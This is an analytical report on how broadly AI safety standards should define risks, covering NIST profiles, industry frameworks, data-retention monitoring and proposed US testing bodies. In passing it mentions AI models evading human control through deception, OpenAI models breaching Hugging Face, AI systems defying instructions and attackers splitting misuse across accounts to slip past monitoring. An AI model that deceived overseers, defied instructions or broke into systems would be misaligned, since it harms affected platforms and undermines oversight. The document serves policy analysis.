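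She also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who reserves the word "catastrophe" for a single decisive event. On that definition, a series of events that does great damage only in total does not qualify until something decisive happens. But the choice of definition does not settle what makes a society vulnerable. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh draws on Kasirzadeh's distinction to reply to the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. She argues that their model would have to become more complicated to include a wider range of mechanisms.

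The serious difficulty for someone drafting a standard is setting the threshold. Kasirzadeh writes that accumulating risks may cross "critical thresholds", but leaves their values to other work. She suggests that setting one would require risk assessment, historical precedents, expert consensus and regular updating. Without a threshold, drafters would find it hard to distinguish harms that wear down society from those that are merely bad, so almost any harm could qualify for the standard's list of risks.

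Setting a limit on each model would also work poorly, because the damage accumulates across companies. Ten developers could each keep fraud below some permitted level while the total kept rising. It would help if all of them recorded the same harms in the same categories, so that somebody could add them up. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, proposes a similar system, an AI version of aviation's confidential database of near misses, with shared categories for root causes. Accumulation is therefore a strong reason to name and monitor small harms, but a weak reason to set a limit on each.

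### Hazards nobody has foreseen

Every list of risks reflects what its drafters knew at the time. This is a particular problem for foundation models because, as NIST notes, people can use them in fields and systems that the developer never expressly considered. Those uses can create new hazards after the list is finished.

Tests have the same weakness. In red teaming, people try to make a system fail or do harm, and they can only try what occurs to them. CDT and Data & Society give the example of a team made up only of specialists in gain-of-function research, which alters what a pathogen can do. Such a team might neglect the risk that someone uses the model to spread disinformation about an emerging outbreak. Experts in complex cyberattacks might similarly spend too little time on phishing, the use of deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money.

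Research literature can also be a poor guide to which risks will matter next. The search by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues covered papers up to 2023 and found many on bias but fewer that focused on people's overdependence on AI. Someone drafting a standard who ranked harms by number of papers would have put overdependence low on the list. But by July 2024, NIST had included over-reliance and emotional entanglement among the twelve risks in AI 600-1.

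Those twelve did not include loss of control, though, so this argument counts against any fixed list, even a long one. A longer list has fewer gaps, but people can find unlisted hazards only if they keep looking. In its 2024 draft, NIST recommended that developers consider giving outside experts access to a model for open-ended experiments, to find forms of misuse the developers had missed.

But an open-ended duty to look for hazards is difficult to enforce. Any developer can say that it looked, and an inspector can always think of another place it should have looked. If a hazard appears later, nobody can easily tell whether the search was careless or the hazard was unforeseeable.

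An inspector can at least examine how the developer searched for risks. Under the NIST draft, a developer could document how it chose its threat profiles (descriptions of who might misuse the model and how), why it judged their coverage adequate and which experts took part. An inspector could then see, for example, that two afternoons with the company's own engineers was a less thorough search than several weeks with outside specialists. Good records make neglect easier to see, although they do not guarantee that the search will succeed.

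This argument supports a duty to search widely for hazards and to search again after release. A developer could have that duty even under a standard that named only four risks. The argument cannot support a limit, because nobody can set one for a hazard they have not identified.

### Safeguards that create risks of their own

A safeguard can reduce one risk and increase another. NIST acknowledged in 2024 that some protections against misuse may harm transparency, research and users' privacy. EPIC thought this treated privacy too lightly and asked for privacy recommendations under all seven objectives in NIST's draft. CDT accepted the need for monitoring but objected to methods that would have developers read users' conversations indiscriminately.

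In 2026 data retention became a subject of commercial dispute. Many business customers want zero data retention, meaning the AI provider does not keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request. But some misuse is visible only across several interactions. An attacker can probe the safeguards repeatedly, or spread the work over several accounts so that each request looks like routine research. A system that checks each request separately and keeps no record of it may miss the pattern.

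Anthropic initially stored prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days to support its safety work, under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, in force from 9 June 2026. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that business customers had to accept this storage to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

OpenAI previewed a different method, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August. Automated systems examine related interactions together while the content stays in storage that the customer controls, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). OpenAI was also developing a version in which it stores the content itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. When the system finds signs of misuse, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert but not the text. The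 customer sees the full alert and can choose to share the content, for instance to appeal against a decision. The one exception is images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for staff to review because US law requires it to report such material.

The system still depends on records. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a guide by the AI consultancy Convective, reports that OpenAI began rolling it out in phases on 22 September. The system encrypts some prompts and responses and keeps them in the customer's own storage for 30 days. Anthropic's rule set the same period but differed in who holds the data and who can read it. Anthropic dropped its requirement after business customers objected, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

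In its August 2026 newsletter, OpenAI wrote, "Safety and privacy advance together." This comes close to saying that good engineering removes the conflict between the two, and that a standard on misuse can leave privacy to privacy law. OpenAI was less confident a year earlier, when its chief executive wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that some of the company's principles were in conflict (Altman, 2025).

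The engineering reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. If OpenAI's staff cannot read a flagged exchange, they need the customer's help to find out whether the alert was false, and a customer who is misusing the model has little reason to help. Zero retention also never applied to consumer plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Someone who asks a chatbot about an illness has much less bargaining power than a bank, which can negotiate over its data or take its business elsewhere.

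There is a real case for limiting the privacy risks of monitoring as well as assessing them. Suppose a standard sets strict requirements for detecting misuse but only mentions privacy. A developer that has to choose between the two will probably collect more data, because it can fail the standard on misuse but not on privacy. The standard could prevent this by capping how long a developer may keep conversations for monitoring, or by restricting who may read them. These limits would apply only to monitoring and would leave other threats to privacy, such as personal information in training data, to other rules.

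### Who decides which risks count

The last argument is about who chooses the risks a standard covers. Tests can help show what a model can do, but not whether a standard should give more weight to a small chance of a pandemic or to frequent discrimination in hiring. That depends on what people value, and different groups may reasonably disagree.

In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) argue that lists of risks only appear objective. Institutions with their own incentives decide what to name and measure, and the technical vocabulary makes those decisions harder to notice. Companies' lists help them set priorities and comply with regulation, but can also influence what everyone else regards as a risk.

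One of Domino and Weedon's examples is the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026. They argue that early accounts focused on the models and gave too little attention to the people who designed the exercise, or to the consequences for users and other platforms. If people think of risk as something inside a model, they will tend to leave it to the companies and technical experts who test models, and questions about rights and compensation will get less attention.

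Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy wrote *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* in July 2026 about a proposed US standards body for frontier AI. Nguyen was previously chief AI officer at the US National Security Agency, and Tabassi was chief AI adviser at NIST. The three predicted that the public would not trust a body that measured only what companies and security agencies fear and did not examine jobs, privacy and inequality. They also expected US allies to be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body as an arbiter of international standards. Without that trust, they argued, the body's approval would be worth little to the companies that obtained it.

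They would therefore reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest organisations, and protect funding for assessments of rights issues such as privacy. They would also bar AI companies from funding work to define "safe", but let them pay for shared testing equipment.

A long list involves value judgements too. China's broad rules for generative AI include "subverting state power", which is not a neutral choice. Nguyen and colleagues predict that covering many risks will produce trust, but this is uncertain. They offer no survey or comparison of regulators as evidence, and they concede that there is no settled science of assessing frontier models. A body that published doubtful scores for a model's effect on inequality might lose more trust than one that published none. They propose that the body should say its early results are provisional, and should certify companies' processes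 and continuous monitoring instead of single test scores. This would make its reporting more honest, but the public might still not trust the results.

Kasirzadeh argues that a narrow focus on extinction does harm when it crowds out other research or erodes public trust. She accepts that focus has value, and some people defend this one because it concentrates attention and money. But she thinks visible short-term benefits can help sustain support for work on distant dangers. She adds that people can agree that AI models used in finance should resist manipulation, even if they never agree on the probability of extinction.

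With Balint Gyevnar, she also reviewed 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety published up to November 2023. Very few dealt explicitly with extinction, and about two-thirds proposed or tested concrete ways to reduce a risk. These findings are evidence against the idea that safety research is mainly about extinction, but they don't show that the most common topics are the most dangerous. The review also leaves out later research on more recent models.

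The argument about trust mostly supports letting more people help choose the risks and paying for assessments that companies and security agencies might not request. Nguyen and colleagues want the new body to look at jobs and inequality, but even they do not propose a maximum for either.

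## The case for a short list of severe risks

People who want a short list argue that a few hazards need unusual treatment, such as testing before release and the power to block a release, and that a standard that tried to treat every harm this way would do it badly. They rarely deny that discrimination or loss of privacy matters, but they would cover such harms in other documents. The modern version of this view dates from 2023, and in 2026 it shaped several prominent US proposals for governing frontier models.

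### Three reasons for separate rules

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Its 24 authors came from universities, research institutes and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Ziosi and colleagues still used the definition in October 2025 when they compared company frameworks with international standards. The definition makes severe danger part of what "frontier" means, whereas people often use the word just for the most capable models of the day. Anyone who adopts it therefore limits the subject to severe risks before drawing up a list.

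The authors used "severe" to mean significant physical harm, or disruption of key functions of society on a global scale, through misuse or accident. They gave four examples: helping a non-expert make a new biological or chemical weapon, producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

They wanted targeted rules for three reasons. The first is that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers use more computing power, but a particular ability can improve suddenly. A foundation model can also attempt far too many tasks for anyone to test them all, and users find new abilities after release, for example by connecting the model to other software.

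The second reason is that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model in use, because people keep finding ways around its safeguards. The third is that models spread. Training one cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running it cost far less, so many more people could misuse a model than could make one. When Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, users posted the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on public websites within a week.

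These reasons count against relying only on rules for particular sectors. A health regulator can inspect hospitals, but a terrorist seeking a pathogen will not register with a regulator. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted developers to have duties that start before release.

That is a good argument for regulating models, but a weaker one for limiting the rules to severe hazards. An image generator can also surprise its makers, and people can copy it or get around its filters. Two of the paper's examples involve smaller harms. One is using an image model to alter someone's picture without consent, which may be harassment. The other is StyleGAN, a face generator that Nvidia released openly in February 2019. Its pictures turned up on fake social media accounts later that year.

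The paper's list is short because it focuses on severe risks, but it doesn't claim that other risks need no rules. It says that governments should urgently address the risks of existing systems, and that frontier regulation should complement those efforts. It also says that developers could adapt some of its proposed standards to guard against a range of risks in other models. Citing the paper as a case against any broad standard therefore overstates its position.

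### Severity and irreversibility

AI companies set out their own reasons in the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It describes four features of the risks that belong in a company safety framework:

- the model adds to the danger, compared with existing tools such as search engines;
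- the harm could be severe and large in scale, affecting many people or costing tens of billions of dollars;
- there is a credible path to extreme harm, even if it is unlikely;
- the harm could be instantaneous or irreversible, with little warning.

The second feature requires much more damage than California's SB 53 does. The forum also cites the UK's national risk register, which classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people. That threshold is also far higher than SB 53's. Supporters of short lists therefore still have to agree on how severe a risk must be to be included.

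Advocates of a short list give rare disasters so much weight because their expected toll can far exceed that of more ordinary failures. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that someone uses a model to start a pandemic that kills 10 million people. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year, a hundred times that of a failure that kills 100 people every year. Nobody knows the real probability, but even someone who gives the 1 in 1,000 estimate only a 10 percent chance of being right, and otherwise thinks the risk is zero, should expect 1,000 deaths a year. The two expected tolls are equal only if the overall probability falls to 1 in 100,000 a year.

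The argument is stronger because some severe harms can't be reversed. Developers usually learn by releasing a product, watching it fail and correcting it. A lender that finds its credit model is biased can repair the model and at least partly compensate the people it turned away. Nobody can undo the harm of a pandemic in this way, so the precautions have to be in place beforehand.

These are strong reasons to set the strictest limits on severe hazards, but they don't justify ignoring other risks, since a developer that tests for pathogens can also record complaints about bias. The forum notes that many developers have broader risk policies, and describes frontier frameworks as an additional layer of scrutiny. Smaller harms can also be irreversible, such as a suicide or the spread of a fake nude picture online, where the victim cannot recall every copy. The forum's criteria exclude such cases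 because of their scale. They also favour sudden harms over gradual ones, so the accumulating damage that worries Kasirzadeh would not easily qualify, however large it became.

The first criterion requires a choice of baseline, which is a problem even for people who accept the other criteria. A developer can measure the danger its model adds against the tools available at a fixed date, as OpenAI does, or against those available now. If the baseline is current tools, each release can look like a small step beyond a rival's model while the total danger keeps growing, which the forum calls "risk creep". A hazard could even drop off the list once every leading model posed it. But a fixed baseline could hold back a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards. The forum regards the choice as unresolved.

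### What existing law already covers

Discrimination, fraud and defamation were unlawful long before foundation models. Victims can sue and regulators can investigate, so a new safety standard might seem more useful for hazards that current rules were not written to address, such as a model that escapes its developer's control.

Anderljung and colleagues also used existing law to narrow their proposal, though for a different purpose. They excluded narrow models, such as one built to find the most toxic chemicals. They thought existing laws should already cover the deliberate creation of a dangerous narrow model, and that the developer's state of mind makes liability easier to establish. The developer of a general-purpose model rarely intends any particular harm, so a law that depends on intent could miss both a model's help with a weapon and its false accusation against a stranger.

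The hazards on the short list are often illegal too. Murder and breaking into computer networks are crimes in most countries. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI faced a class action in 2026 over the Hugging Face breach. The plaintiffs relied on California's computer fraud statute and argued that the incident's autonomous nature was not a sufficient defence. The existence of a law is therefore not enough to determine what goes on the list.

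A better version of the argument is that legal remedies after the event are inadequate for the most severe harms. A company can pay damages to someone its chatbot defamed, and the prospect of paying gives it a reason to be careful. The threat of a lawsuit is too weak a deterrent for a pandemic, because no company could pay for the damage, and a firm that would already be bankrupt has no more to lose from causing a worse disaster. This difference is a sound reason for controls before release.

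But this argument assumes that the law works for the smaller harms. Duball reports that Anthropic told prospective investors in 2026 that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbot, and cited uncertainty about which laws might apply to chatbot harms. If one of the largest developers cannot tell which laws apply, a user with far less legal help will struggle too. US states have been writing new rules on chatbots and automated decisions, which suggests that their legislators found the older laws inadequate. People also have to know about a harm before they can go to court, and a job applicant whom a biased model ranked low may see only a rejection.

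The argument from existing law has to be made separately for each harm. It is fairly convincing for ordinary fraud, where the victim notices the loss and the offence is familiar. It is weaker for hidden discrimination, and for a teenager's emotional dependence on a chatbot, where it is much less clear what the law requires of the developer.

### Scarce testers and attention

Testing a frontier model for severe hazards takes rare expertise and a lot of computing power. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a US testing body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He wrote that the body would need substantial funding for expertise and computing power, and he expected it to revise its tests perhaps every quarter because models would soon outgrow them.

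Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) argues that official testing is especially valuable at the frontier because governments hold sensitive data and specialist knowledge that companies lack. A laboratory whose staff may work with nuclear secrets should probably not spend its time on copyright. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has been unstable. Its director resigned in July after about three months in the job, according to Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026).

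Supporters of broader coverage can reply that different harms need different experts. A company that stopped testing for discrimination would have to retrain or replace its fairness testers to get more work done on biological weapons, and an outside group that studies sexual images may not want to change subject.

Money, computing time and the attention of senior staff can be moved from one risk to another. If a model has to pass 40 tests before release and the board sees 40 scores, a score showing that the model gives serious help with a pathogen may get less discussion than it should. Limited resources are therefore a good reason for a single testing body with a fixed budget to concentrate on a few hazards. They are a weaker reason for a published standard to do so, since its many users can hire different specialists and the standard can specify which results need a senior decision.

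### Agreement between rivals

The Frontier Model Forum says that governments generally acknowledge the risks in company safety frameworks, and that international laws or norms already apply to some of them. The treaties against biological and chemical weapons are examples. It says culture may shape how people see other AI risks. Two governments that disagree about hateful speech may both fear an engineered virus, so a short list of severe risks gives them a starting point for shared standards.

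There is some evidence of this shared concern. Twenty-one countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI on 22 September 2026, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Competing companies have also worked together on severe risks through the forum.

However, this agreement is limited. The forum identifies an emerging consensus on CBRN weapons, advanced cyberattacks and dangerous autonomous behaviour. Each member's framework covers at least two of these three areas, so some may omit the third. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also disagreed about whether manipulation belongs on the list. *AIR 2024* found that government rules in the EU, the United States and China all covered privacy and discrimination, so agreement extends beyond catastrophic risks.

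States can also agree that a hazard is serious much more easily than they can agree to a limit. Kahn points out that a US body could require foreign companies to pass its tests before selling in the American market, but this would not stop a government from building a dangerous model for its own military. To prevent that, rival states would have to accept inspection, or at least trust each other's reports, and a shorter list does not make either easy.

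### Safety rules and speech

A short list may also reduce the risk that a safety rule becomes a rule about speech. The forum comes close to this argument when it mentions culture, but does not develop it. An evaluator can test whether a model helps with a biological weapon by checking whether a novice using it gets further with certain tasks, regardless of the novice's politics. But limiting misinformation or hateful content requires someone to decide what is false or hateful, and a government with that power may use it against its critics, as China's rules for generative AI show.

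This is a serious objection to some entries on broad lists, but it does not apply to many others. A rule against sexual images of real people depends on whether the person consented, and a rule against reciting private medical records depends on whose records they are. If a hiring tool ranks women below equally qualified men, correcting the ranking does not require anyone to judge an opinion.

Short lists can also raise concerns about free speech. Anderljung and colleagues included persuasive disinformation among their examples of dangerous capabilities, and Google DeepMind's framework includes harmful manipulation. These concerns are a reason to be careful with any hazard that requires a judgement about opinions, whether the list is long or short.

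In their 2026 paper, Ziosi and colleagues take frontier safety to cover more than weapons and loss of control. Their introduction lists deceptive content, inequalities made worse by biased outputs, and offensive cyber capabilities among the significant safety risks of frontier AI. The same models can produce all of these harms, so anyone writing a standard for frontier models has to justify leaving some of them out.

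### A US standard for "unique" risks

The short-list view may soon have a formal standard. In June 2026, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) invited people to join project INCITS 594202x, "Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI" (*Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026). INCITS is a committee that ANSI accredits to write information technology standards.

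The proposed framework would address the distinct risks that the most advanced general-purpose systems may pose to public safety and security. ANSI gives advanced cyber threats and biological threats as examples. The framework would cover every stage of risk management. It would be a separate document because these systems are changing quickly and need something "fit-for-purpose". Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, said the standard would keep risk management in step with the technology.

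Most of the excluded risks will probably be excluded because they are not "unique." Bias and privacy loss occur in much older software, so a committee could easily leave them to other standards. But cyberattacks are also old, and the project includes them, which suggests that "unique" means something closer to the forum's first criterion, a danger that frontier models make substantially worse. On that reading, someone could argue for including emotional dependence on chatbots, which older software rarely caused to the same degree.

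INCITS works by consensus, and ANSI invited civil society and academics to take part alongside companies and government. They could make that argument before the scope is settled. In June the project was still recruiting contributors.

### From Hassabis's proposal to a Standards Authority

Hassabis wanted a body that would do more than write standards. It would test frontier models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and "other high-risk domains", and would check whether AI agents deceive people or try to get around their safeguards. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown in development.

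Demis Hassabis gave the speed of progress and the intensity of competition as his main reasons. He said in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* that open models could have dangerous cyber abilities, and far graver biological and nuclear ones, within 18 months.

The proposal overlaps with a broader list of risks only in testing whether AI-generated images carry digital watermarks, which could help people recognise fake pictures. But the body would test only models that reached a certain score on its benchmarks, so a weaker image generator that produced fake nude pictures on request would be exempt.

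Hassabis wrote in his essay that technologists alone should not settle the economic and philosophical questions AI will raise, such as how to share abundance or what gives life meaning. Discrimination and privacy fall somewhere between these questions and the national security tests, and he does not say in the essay who should handle them.

The proposal drew wide support, including from Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, and Elon Musk called it a good starting point. Critics focused on FINRA, the industry-funded regulator of US stockbrokers that served as the model for the new body. Kahn describes research by a consulting firm, SLCG, into FINRA's power to label high-risk brokerages as restricted. FINRA labelled no firms in the first year, though SLCG thought at least 13 deserved it. Yoshua Bengio wanted a clear timetable for making the tests mandatory, and independent audits of whether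 companies met the standards.

OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Government oversight was an important part of the plan, but the draft executive order that would have arranged it did not win enough support within the Trump administration. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies intended to go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

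The companies tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan reports that it would set standards for pre-release testing and incident reporting, and certify outside auditors. Its enforcement powers were undecided. These functions could apply to almost any harm; incident reports, for example, could cover suicides as well as cyberattacks. In practice, the scope will depend on what the founding companies ask it to cover, and their own frameworks focus on severe risks. Nguyen and colleagues' warning about public trust would apply more strongly to this version than to one with government oversight.

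### The Joint Commitment with the White House

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a set of voluntary promises at the White House. President Trump published them as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", and they are also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "Super Intelligence" here just means AI.

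The signatories agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether the models behave as their developers intend), and to give oversight staff enough power to keep models from hacking into other systems. Outside auditors would assess these controls, and an independent committee of each company's board would review the results. The agreement came amid a series of security incidents, including the Hugging Face breach, and growing calls to slow frontier development.

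Duball's account of the commitments mentions no promises about discrimination, privacy or users' mental health. A determined auditor might treat some of these as "alignment" problems, because a model that encourages a distressed user to self-harm is not behaving as its developer intended. But the signatories would have to accept that reading, and the announcement included no means of enforcement, though Trump called the agreement "morally binding".

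In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the commitment as a step towards self-regulation but noted that it left questions about frontier AI unanswered. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it a start. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. If the commitment becomes law, its narrow wording will matter much more, because auditors will check what the text requires and companies will have little reason to pay for anything else.

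### Microsoft's "AI Safety Can't Wait"

Microsoft did not sign the accord, and in a paper on 8 December it proposed stronger measures. It called for a law requiring the most advanced models to undergo government testing before release. It also proposed that cloud companies check who is buying large amounts of computing power, and that every high-consequence AI system have an external "safety brake" that can stop it.

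The main hazards in scope are loss of human control, cyberattacks, biological threats and AI systems that build more capable successors without meaningful human oversight. The paper also asks governments to prepare for advances that could break encryption or help design dangerous chemicals. In an accompanying post, *AI safety can't wait*, Microsoft's president, Smith (2026), cited AI systems that had defied instructions in 2026 and cyberattacks that had taken down services. He also argued that companies in a race without rules will not restrain themselves.

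Microsoft is less definite about limits than about testing. *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves* (Giella, 2026) lists legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities as the first of the company's five steps for lawmakers. The paper's summary calls only for an evidence-based conversation about whether to put such capabilities off-limits. It is firmer about autonomous AI research, calling for restrictions that tighten as systems become more capable and need less human direction.

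The paper acknowledges that it "does not address every risk", and Microsoft covers many of the others elsewhere. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes the company's internal Responsible AI Standard, which is based on principles that include fairness, privacy and inclusiveness. In September, *Safe Participation Framework* (Jackson and Benn, 2026) introduced Microsoft's separate policy on young people's safety.

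This is the most defensible form of the short-list view, with each kind of harm covered in a document suited to it. But the documents differ greatly in force. If Congress adopted Microsoft's proposals unchanged, a frontier model would need a government test for cyberattack before release, while its fairness would depend on existing law and a company standard that Microsoft can rewrite at any time.

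## The case for identifying risks broadly and setting strict limits for a few

Even if each kind of harm has its own document, as at Microsoft, someone still has to decide which harm goes where and how strict each document should be. Under the middle position, developers would decide this by searching for harms of every kind, selecting a few for strict limits, and assigning the rest to whichever firm can best deal with them. Together, the standards would then be broad, even if each one was short.

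### Layers of safety standards

Committees that write product standards already divide their work into layers. ISO/IEC's Guide 51 describes three main types of safety standard:

- a basic safety standard, which gives concepts, principles and requirements for a wide range of products;
- a group safety standard, which covers safety aspects that several products share, when more than one committee deals with those products;
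- a product safety standard, which covers one product or family of products within a single committee's scope.

A fourth type mainly concerns something other than safety but contains some safety clauses.

Product standards refer to more general ones, so their drafters don't have to repeat the general rules. In machinery, for example, ISO 12100 gives principles for designing any safe machine. Some other standards cover parts that many machines share, such as emergency stops, and others cover a single type of machine, such as industrial robots. The committee writing the robot standard can then concentrate on the dangers of a moving arm.

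For AI, the basic layer would contain the parts that apply to almost any system: definitions, a procedure for finding hazards, a way to decide how much risk is tolerable, and rules for keeping records. The group layer would cover hazards that many products inherit from a foundation model, such as help with weapons. The product layer would cover particular uses. A standard for tutoring apps, for example, could describe the pupils, how they are likely to misuse the app, and how to test its marking.

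Foundation models don't fit easily into the group layer, because the apps built on them, such as a hiring tool and a tutoring app, may have little in common except the model. A committee could instead treat the model as a product with its own standard. Either arrangement could work if the standards for apps specify which hazards the model's standard already covers.

Layered standards make some arguments about breadth unnecessary. Experts on pathogens and experts on education don't have to agree about how serious a biased grade is, because they can sit on different committees. The committees must still agree on where one standard ends and another begins, and Guide 51 calls for close coordination between them. Anyone proposing a standard should also establish who will apply it, whom it will affect and whether testers will use it. A standard for testers needs measurable requirements, unlike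 one that only defines terms. ISO/IEC confirmed the guide as current in July 2025, so this advice still applies to committees starting work on AI.

### A general framework with a profile for foundation models

Another way to cover many risks is to write a general framework and leave the detail to companion documents called profiles. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, released in January 2023, divides the work into four functions: setting policies and responsibilities ("Govern"), identifying risks in context ("Map"), assessing them ("Measure"), and deciding which to reduce, avoid or accept ("Manage"). A profile adapts these functions to a particular technology or sector. NIST's profile for generative AI, for example, covers twelve risks.

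Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, adapted the framework for developers of large foundation models. The authors worked mainly at the University of California, Berkeley. Their profile, now in version 1.1, gives priority to certain steps as the minimum a developer should do. In rough order, the developer should:

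1. take on the tasks for which it has enough information or ability to act, or substantially more than other firms in the supply chain;
2. identify foreseeable uses, misuses and effects, from help with weapons to effects on fundamental rights;
3. identify whether the model could cause significant, severe or catastrophic harm;
4. test the model with red teams, and keep track of important risks that nobody can yet measure;
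5. set thresholds for unacceptable risk and apply safeguards;
6. report the risks it has found to downstream developers, regulators, users and affected communities, as appropriate;
7. check all these steps again before deciding whether to go ahead with a major stage of development or release.

Developers should repeat the search for uses and misuses at major milestones, and at least once a year. They should plan to use what users and downstream developers discover about the model, as well as any signs of misuse.

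The third step narrows the list of risks by severity, but severe harm includes more than weapons and loss of control. Barrett and colleagues also list "correlated bias and discrimination" as a factor that could lead to it, because harms to individuals can add up or occur together. If one employer's software ranks women too low, an applicant can try another employer, but she may get the same result everywhere if every employer's software runs on the same biased model.

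The profile cites a rule for unacceptable risk from NIST's framework, under which development and deployment should safely stop when, for example, significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already occurring, or a catastrophic risk is present. They can resume once the developer can manage the risk sufficiently. Only the last of these conditions requires a catastrophic risk. A chatbot that was already contributing to suicides could meet the condition for severe harm, even though California's SB 53 would not treat it as a catastrophic risk.

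This rule applies to any kind of harm, but it is vague. NIST does not quantify "significant" or "severe", and each organisation sets its own tolerance for risk. The Berkeley team argued for firmer rules in Tech Policy Press' *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems*, calling for mandatory standards with criteria for unacceptable risk, and for regulators with the authority and resources to enforce them.

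Legislators can also give a voluntary framework some force without making it mandatory. Colorado's original AI Act recognised NIST's framework as a basis for a legal defence, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), but the state repealed and replaced that statute in 2026. NIST is also revising the framework, so profiles based on it may need revising too.

### Search first, then select

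The size of the MIT AI Risk Repository suggests that a broad search will find far more risks than anyone could set limits for, so drafters need a way to choose among them. In their October 2025 comparison, Ziosi and colleagues recommended that future standards for frontier AI combine a comprehensive search with explicit criteria for which risks are in scope, such as plausibility, severity, measurability and immediacy. The EU's Code of Practice similarly combines a search with a few specified risks.

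Plausibility requires a credible account of how the harm would happen. This requirement would exclude, for instance, a scenario in which a translation app builds a weapon on its own. It could also exclude a real hazard that has no precedent, especially if drafters treat a lack of recorded accidents as evidence of safety.

Selecting risks by severity excludes minor harms, such as an occasional wrong answer in a pupil's homework. Whether it also excludes widespread small frauds depends on whether drafters consider the harm to each person or the total harm.

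Requiring risks to be measurable excludes harms that nobody can reliably test for, such as a gradual loss of trust in the news. OpenAI's framework included this requirement. Meta's criteria were otherwise very similar but left it out, so a severe risk that nobody knew how to measure could be within Meta's scope and outside OpenAI's.

The immediacy criterion excludes slow harms, such as pupils gradually losing the ability to write without help. OpenAI and Meta loosened this criterion by accepting harms that are either instantaneous or impossible to remedy, so some slow harms could still qualify.

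Both companies also required a risk to be "net new", which excludes dangers that existed to the same degree before the model. Ziosi and colleagues did not list this requirement among their four, but those were only examples, so the omission may not be deliberate. The requirement would make a large difference for older harms. Discrimination in hiring, for instance, can be plausible, serious and measurable, but it would be hard to classify as net new.

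If standards covered only risks that met all four criteria, the result would be close to a short list. Measurability would be an especially bad test of what to cover, because developers could stop looking at a risk just because they didn't understand it. Barrett and colleagues instead ask developers to track important risks that nobody can yet measure.

The criteria are more useful for deciding how deeply to cover a risk. Standards would require at least an assessment of any plausible risk. They could also prescribe a test for a measurable risk, and set a strict limit if that risk was also severe and either sudden or irreversible. A developer would then have to assess the risk of a gradual loss of trust in the news, but would not have to pass a test for it, because nobody knows how to design one.

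Company safety frameworks offer a way to limit the cost of covering many risks. Ziosi and colleagues describe how Anthropic did an initial assessment of a model's abilities, then a more comprehensive one where appropriate. Microsoft looked for early signs of a dangerous ability and tested in more depth if it found them. General risk management standards rarely included such triggers for further testing. A broad standard could use them for ordinary harms as well. For example, a company could quickly compare marks across groups of pupils and pay for a full study only if it found a gap.

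### Evidence that passes down the supply chain

A small company that builds an app on someone else's model cannot repeat all the developer's tests. It may lack the experts or access to the training data. The Appia Foundation aims to let such companies reuse the developer's evidence. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that supports open-source projects, announced Appia on 17 June 2026. Appia's 13 initial members include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mastercard, Siemens and the insurer Armilla AI.

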